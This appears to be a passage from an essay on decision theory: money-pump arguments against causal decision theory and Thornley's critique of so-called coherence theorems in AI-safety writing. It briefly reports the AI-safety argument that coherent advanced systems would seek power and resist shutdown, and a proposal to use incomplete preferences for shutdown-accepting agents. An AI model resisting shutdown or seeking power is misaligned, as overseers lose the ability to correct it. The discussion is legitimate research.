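The longer meetings led to papers, but slowly. Easwaran had his idea in 2013, and the special issue came out in 2021. The journal received Oesterheld's manuscript in January 2018 and accepted it thirteen months later. The format of a meeting may matter less than who attends. Easwaran, Greene and Levinstein were willing to spend several days on MIRI's problems, while philosophers who thought those problems worthless had little reason to go.

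## Two arguments that both communities took up

The two communities have sometimes exchanged arguments outside conferences. In 2021 two computer scientists described a way to take money from people who follow causal decision theory, and a defender of the theory replied in detail. In 2023 a philosopher told AI-safety researchers in a post that a kind of theorem they had cited for years doesn't exist, and several readers argued with him in the comments.

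### An offer that CDT accepts

When told that they leave Newcomb's problem poor, causal decision theorists standardly answer that box B was already empty and they made the best of it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where this answer isn't available because the agent can decline to play and lose nothing.

A seller shows a buyer two closed boxes, B1 and B2. Each costs $1, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. If he buys a box, there is therefore a 25% chance that it holds $3, and his average result is

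0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT he should buy nothing, and Levinstein and Soares's version of FDT agrees. A CDT buyer can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he values each box by how likely he thought it was to be full before he took his own choice into account. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then:

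Chance that B1 is full: p0 + p2

Chance that B2 is full: p0 + p1

These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 50% or more, whatever he believes about the prediction. By CDT's calculation, he can expect to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Suppose he thinks it 60% likely that she predicted B1, 30% likely that she predicted B2 and 10% likely that she predicted neither. B1 then has a 40% chance of being full and B2 a 70% chance, so he buys B2 and expects to gain $1.10. But once he has paid, his purchase is evidence that she predicted it, and he agrees with her that the box is worth only $0.75.

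An average loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He knows he will buy one on Tuesday, though perhaps not which. Under CDT, he treats that future choice like any other fact he has to predict. He expects the purchase to lose him 25 cents, so he pays 20 cents to call it off. He could have kept his money by declining both offers.

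This is a Dutch book argument, the kind philosophers use to defend the axioms of probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept such arguments as a reason to maximise expected utility but ignore this one.

When a CDT agent binds herself in advance to one-box, CDT's defenders can explain this by saying that she will lose her influence over box B once the prediction is made. That explanation doesn't work here, because the seller made her prediction before either decision. The only change between Monday and Tuesday is that the buyer goes from predicting his choice to making it.

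AI-safety researchers were developing similar arguments on their forums. Demski posted one as *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and a revised version followed in October 2020.

### Can the seller predict him?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. This is their reply to a defender of CDT who says that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. Suppose she predicts his choice correctly 55% of the time. She can then use prizes of $2.10 instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT still expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of the boxes, but the box he buys is full only 45% of the time, so he loses about 5 cents on average. Many people are this predictable. By October 2020, one online program for rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. And if the buyer is a deterministic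 computer program, anyone with its code can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin to choose the box. But as with Ahmed's coin in Death in Damascus, CDT never gives him a positive reason to do so. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* him to buy an empty box, so CDT would advise against it.

### Schwarz's answer

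In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box and denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer evaluates the boxes with the probabilities he had before he started deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the buyer knows what he is about to do. As in Death in Damascus, whichever option the buyer leans towards then looks worse than another, so he should remain undecided.

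If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer has as good a chance as someone who chooses by tossing a coin the seller can't see. He then gains about 50 cents on average, more than EDT's followers get by declining, and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

But suppose the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. Being undecided is then worth nothing at best, because any box the buyer ends up with is probably empty. CDT always values one of the boxes at 50 cents or more, so the buyer can't stay undecided, and he can't settle on any option either. Schwarz suggests that declining is still intuitively better than buying. He could also understand someone who says that the norms of rationality don't settle the matter, in which case paying 20 cents may be sensible for a person who knows he is inclined to buy a box "(stupidly)". In another post,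 *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz admits he isn't sure what to say about such cases.

The argument therefore succeeds against the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer call orthodox, and Schwarz doesn't try to save that version. His own version recommends neither buying nor declining. His judgement that declining is better rests on intuition, so he needs a further rule to support it.

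Schwarz found a related case of Ahmed's easier to answer, and he discusses it in *A dutch book against CDT?* An agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that the prediction was right, gaining 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents either way. Ahmed thinks CDT requires this of an agent who initially believes that the predictor expected her to press. Schwarz answers that this belief can change as she deliberates. She can settle on not pressing, which is stable and leaves her with 50 cents once she has bet. He thinks CDT should require the best stable option, and he counts the case as a reason to prefer this to a more permissive CDT that allows any stable option. This answer doesn't help the buyer whose indecision the seller can foresee,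 because he has no stable option.

A harder case comes from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose he has taken A:

| Prediction | If he keeps A | If he swaps A for B |
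|---|---|---|
| He will end up with A | $0 | $100 − $60 = $40 |
| He will end up with B | −$100 | $0 − $60 = −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both rows, so under CDT he should swap whichever box he took. But if the predictor is right, people who swap lose $60 and people who don't lose nothing. Gallow and Schwarz both resist the case against CDT, but they disagree about why this loss shouldn't count against it. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, concedes the behaviour is exploitable but urges caution about condemning CDT for it. As Schwarz reports, Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who can ruin one another while each chooses rationally. Schwarz rejects the comparison because both selves want the same thing, the largest total payoff. He thinks the predictor simply gives CDT's followers worse boxes, as in Newcomb's problem.

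### Changing CDT and keeping two boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also consider ways to repair the theory. On Tuesday the buyer could follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. Refusing both offers beats paying 20 cents, so he would avoid the certain loss. This repair doesn't help with the original offer, where there was no earlier decision. It can also make an agent's choice depend on trivial earlier events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box only because the peppermint offer gave her a decision to make before the scan.

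Another repair is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities. In one set, B1 has a 25% chance of being full and B2 has a 75% chance, and in another these chances are reversed. He judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. Buying either box is then worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every set.

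This repair keeps CDT's best-known verdict but gives up ordinary expected utility, which requires a single set of probabilities. Many AI-safety authors had claimed that anyone who gives up expected utility can be exploited.

### The theorems people cited

Their argument has three steps. First, theorems show that an agent which can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. Third, these systems will therefore behave like expected-utility maximisers. Authors often added that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

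The claim about theorems seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, and Yudkowsky popularised it in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. People in AI safety had already debated the last part of the argument. Rohin Shah denied that coherence makes an agent pursue goals in any worrying sense, and Grace (2021) argued against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

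Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts on LessWrong as EJT, attacked the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He looked up the theorems that people had cited and found that none of them states the claim.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they obey four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
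| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with probabilities derived from preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns beliefs only |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

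The complete class theorem comes closest, so much depends on whether an agent must have complete preferences.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that she can lack a preference without being indifferent, even when she has to choose. If she is indifferent between two jars that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes her prefer it. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

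No assignment of utilities can represent such a gap. If having no preference meant equal utility, the egg and the egg with a dollar would each have the same utility as the album, and therefore as each other. But she prefers the egg with the dollar.

A trader can try to exploit her. She starts with the egg and a dollar. He offers her the album in exchange for both, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and she may accept that too. She now has the egg again but has lost the dollar. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

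But her preferences don't force her to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with a dollar, so she won't take the egg alone, and she keeps the album. She has lost nothing by her own standards, and her preferences are still incomplete.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes her act against a preference if her preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. If she prefers A to B, the rule tells her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then she would prefer A to both, and would have foreseen this and taken A at the start.

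In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend completeness. He assumes separability, the principle McClennen rejected, under which options the agent has already passed up can't affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the AI-safety argument depends on a prediction of what advanced systems will do. If a rule that considers past options protects an agent with no downside, an advanced system might well follow it.

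Supporters of UDT reject separability too, so they are badly placed to object that Thornley's agent considers options that are no longer available.

Thornley compares his rule with one from John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher who suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something she strictly prefers. She would then refuse to trade the egg and dollar for the album, so the money pump couldn't start. But suppose she has only the egg, and can trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, she refuses the first trade and misses the dollar. Thornley's rule, as worded, doesn't prevent this either, because she hasn't turned anything down when she decides to keep the egg. To avoid the mistake, she would have to compare whole plans in advance and rule out any plan that leaves her with something worse than another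 plan would, which she can do without complete preferences.

### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered as a counterexample a small theorem that an agent's preferences aren't circular if nobody can profit by leading it around a circle of trades. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but replied that avoiding circular preferences isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. The commenter acknowledged that even this theorem assumes completeness, because it assumes that the agent puts a price on every exchange.

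After several more rounds, the commenter wrote that they seemed to "agree on the object-level facts", but they still disagreed about whether anyone had made an error. The commenter thought that a summary of a theorem in English needn't list every assumption, and that critics had already questioned whether an AI must have preferences about everything. In the commenter's view, nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, without also arguing that the AI will have goals.

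A critic on LessWrong called the title "straightforwardly wrong" and compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the best known of them, don't always hold. Thornley answered that he was using "coherence theorem" as earlier authors had. The critic thought this definition was bad, and that most of the authors Thornley quoted had claimed less than he said they had. Thornley replied that he was attacking only the weak claim that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. None of the cited theorems establishes this claim.

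The critic also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system that lacked it and didn't look foolish. Thornley said he was working on one. In February 2024, *The Shutdown Problem*, a post on LessWrong, offered incomplete preferences in its subtitle as a way to build a useful agent that doesn't resist being switched off. If incomplete preferences help with this, designers may choose to give them to AI systems, which further weakens the prediction that advanced systems will have complete preferences.

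Philosophers working on AI didn't all agree with Thornley about money pumps. When he asked Adam Bales for comments, Bales sent back his own draft paper on coherence arguments, in which he took a somewhat different view.

Wentworth continued to defend the idea of coherence theorems. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents one for a simple world, where the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state and the agent cares only about the final state. Nothing in this world happens by chance, so the theorem can't by itself show that agents must weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

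### What helped

Both disputes began with a claim that readers could check. Schwarz could identify the assumption he rejected, that the buyer uses his probabilities from before he deliberated. Thornley says the mistake he found persisted because authors were "a little hazy" about which theorems they meant, and that they would have discovered it if they had tried to be exact. His exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum supports this, because it ended with agreement on the content of the theorems. But an exact definition helped less on LessWrong, where his critic rejected it.

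It also helped that the two sides broadly agreed on what counts as failure. Schwarz isn't troubled when two-boxers earn less than one-boxers, but he says it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT permitted choices that together guarantee a loss. Thornley likewise accepts that a capable agent should avoid dominated strategies, and argues that it can do so without complete preferences. But Gallow doesn't think a bad result from a series of choices shows that any one of them was irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer also advise caution about judging theories by such series, and point out that their original offer involves only one decision.

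The authors also knew both literatures. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* and cites Joyce and Gibbard and Harper alongside Yudkowsky and Soares. Thornley had been a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and then took a research post at Oxford. He used a philosopher's book about money pumps to correct an argument that circulated mainly on forums, and he posted the correction there. Knowing both literatures probably helped the criticism reach people who could answer it, although none of the disputants says it made the exchange work, and Schwarz's reply cites only the two papers it answers.
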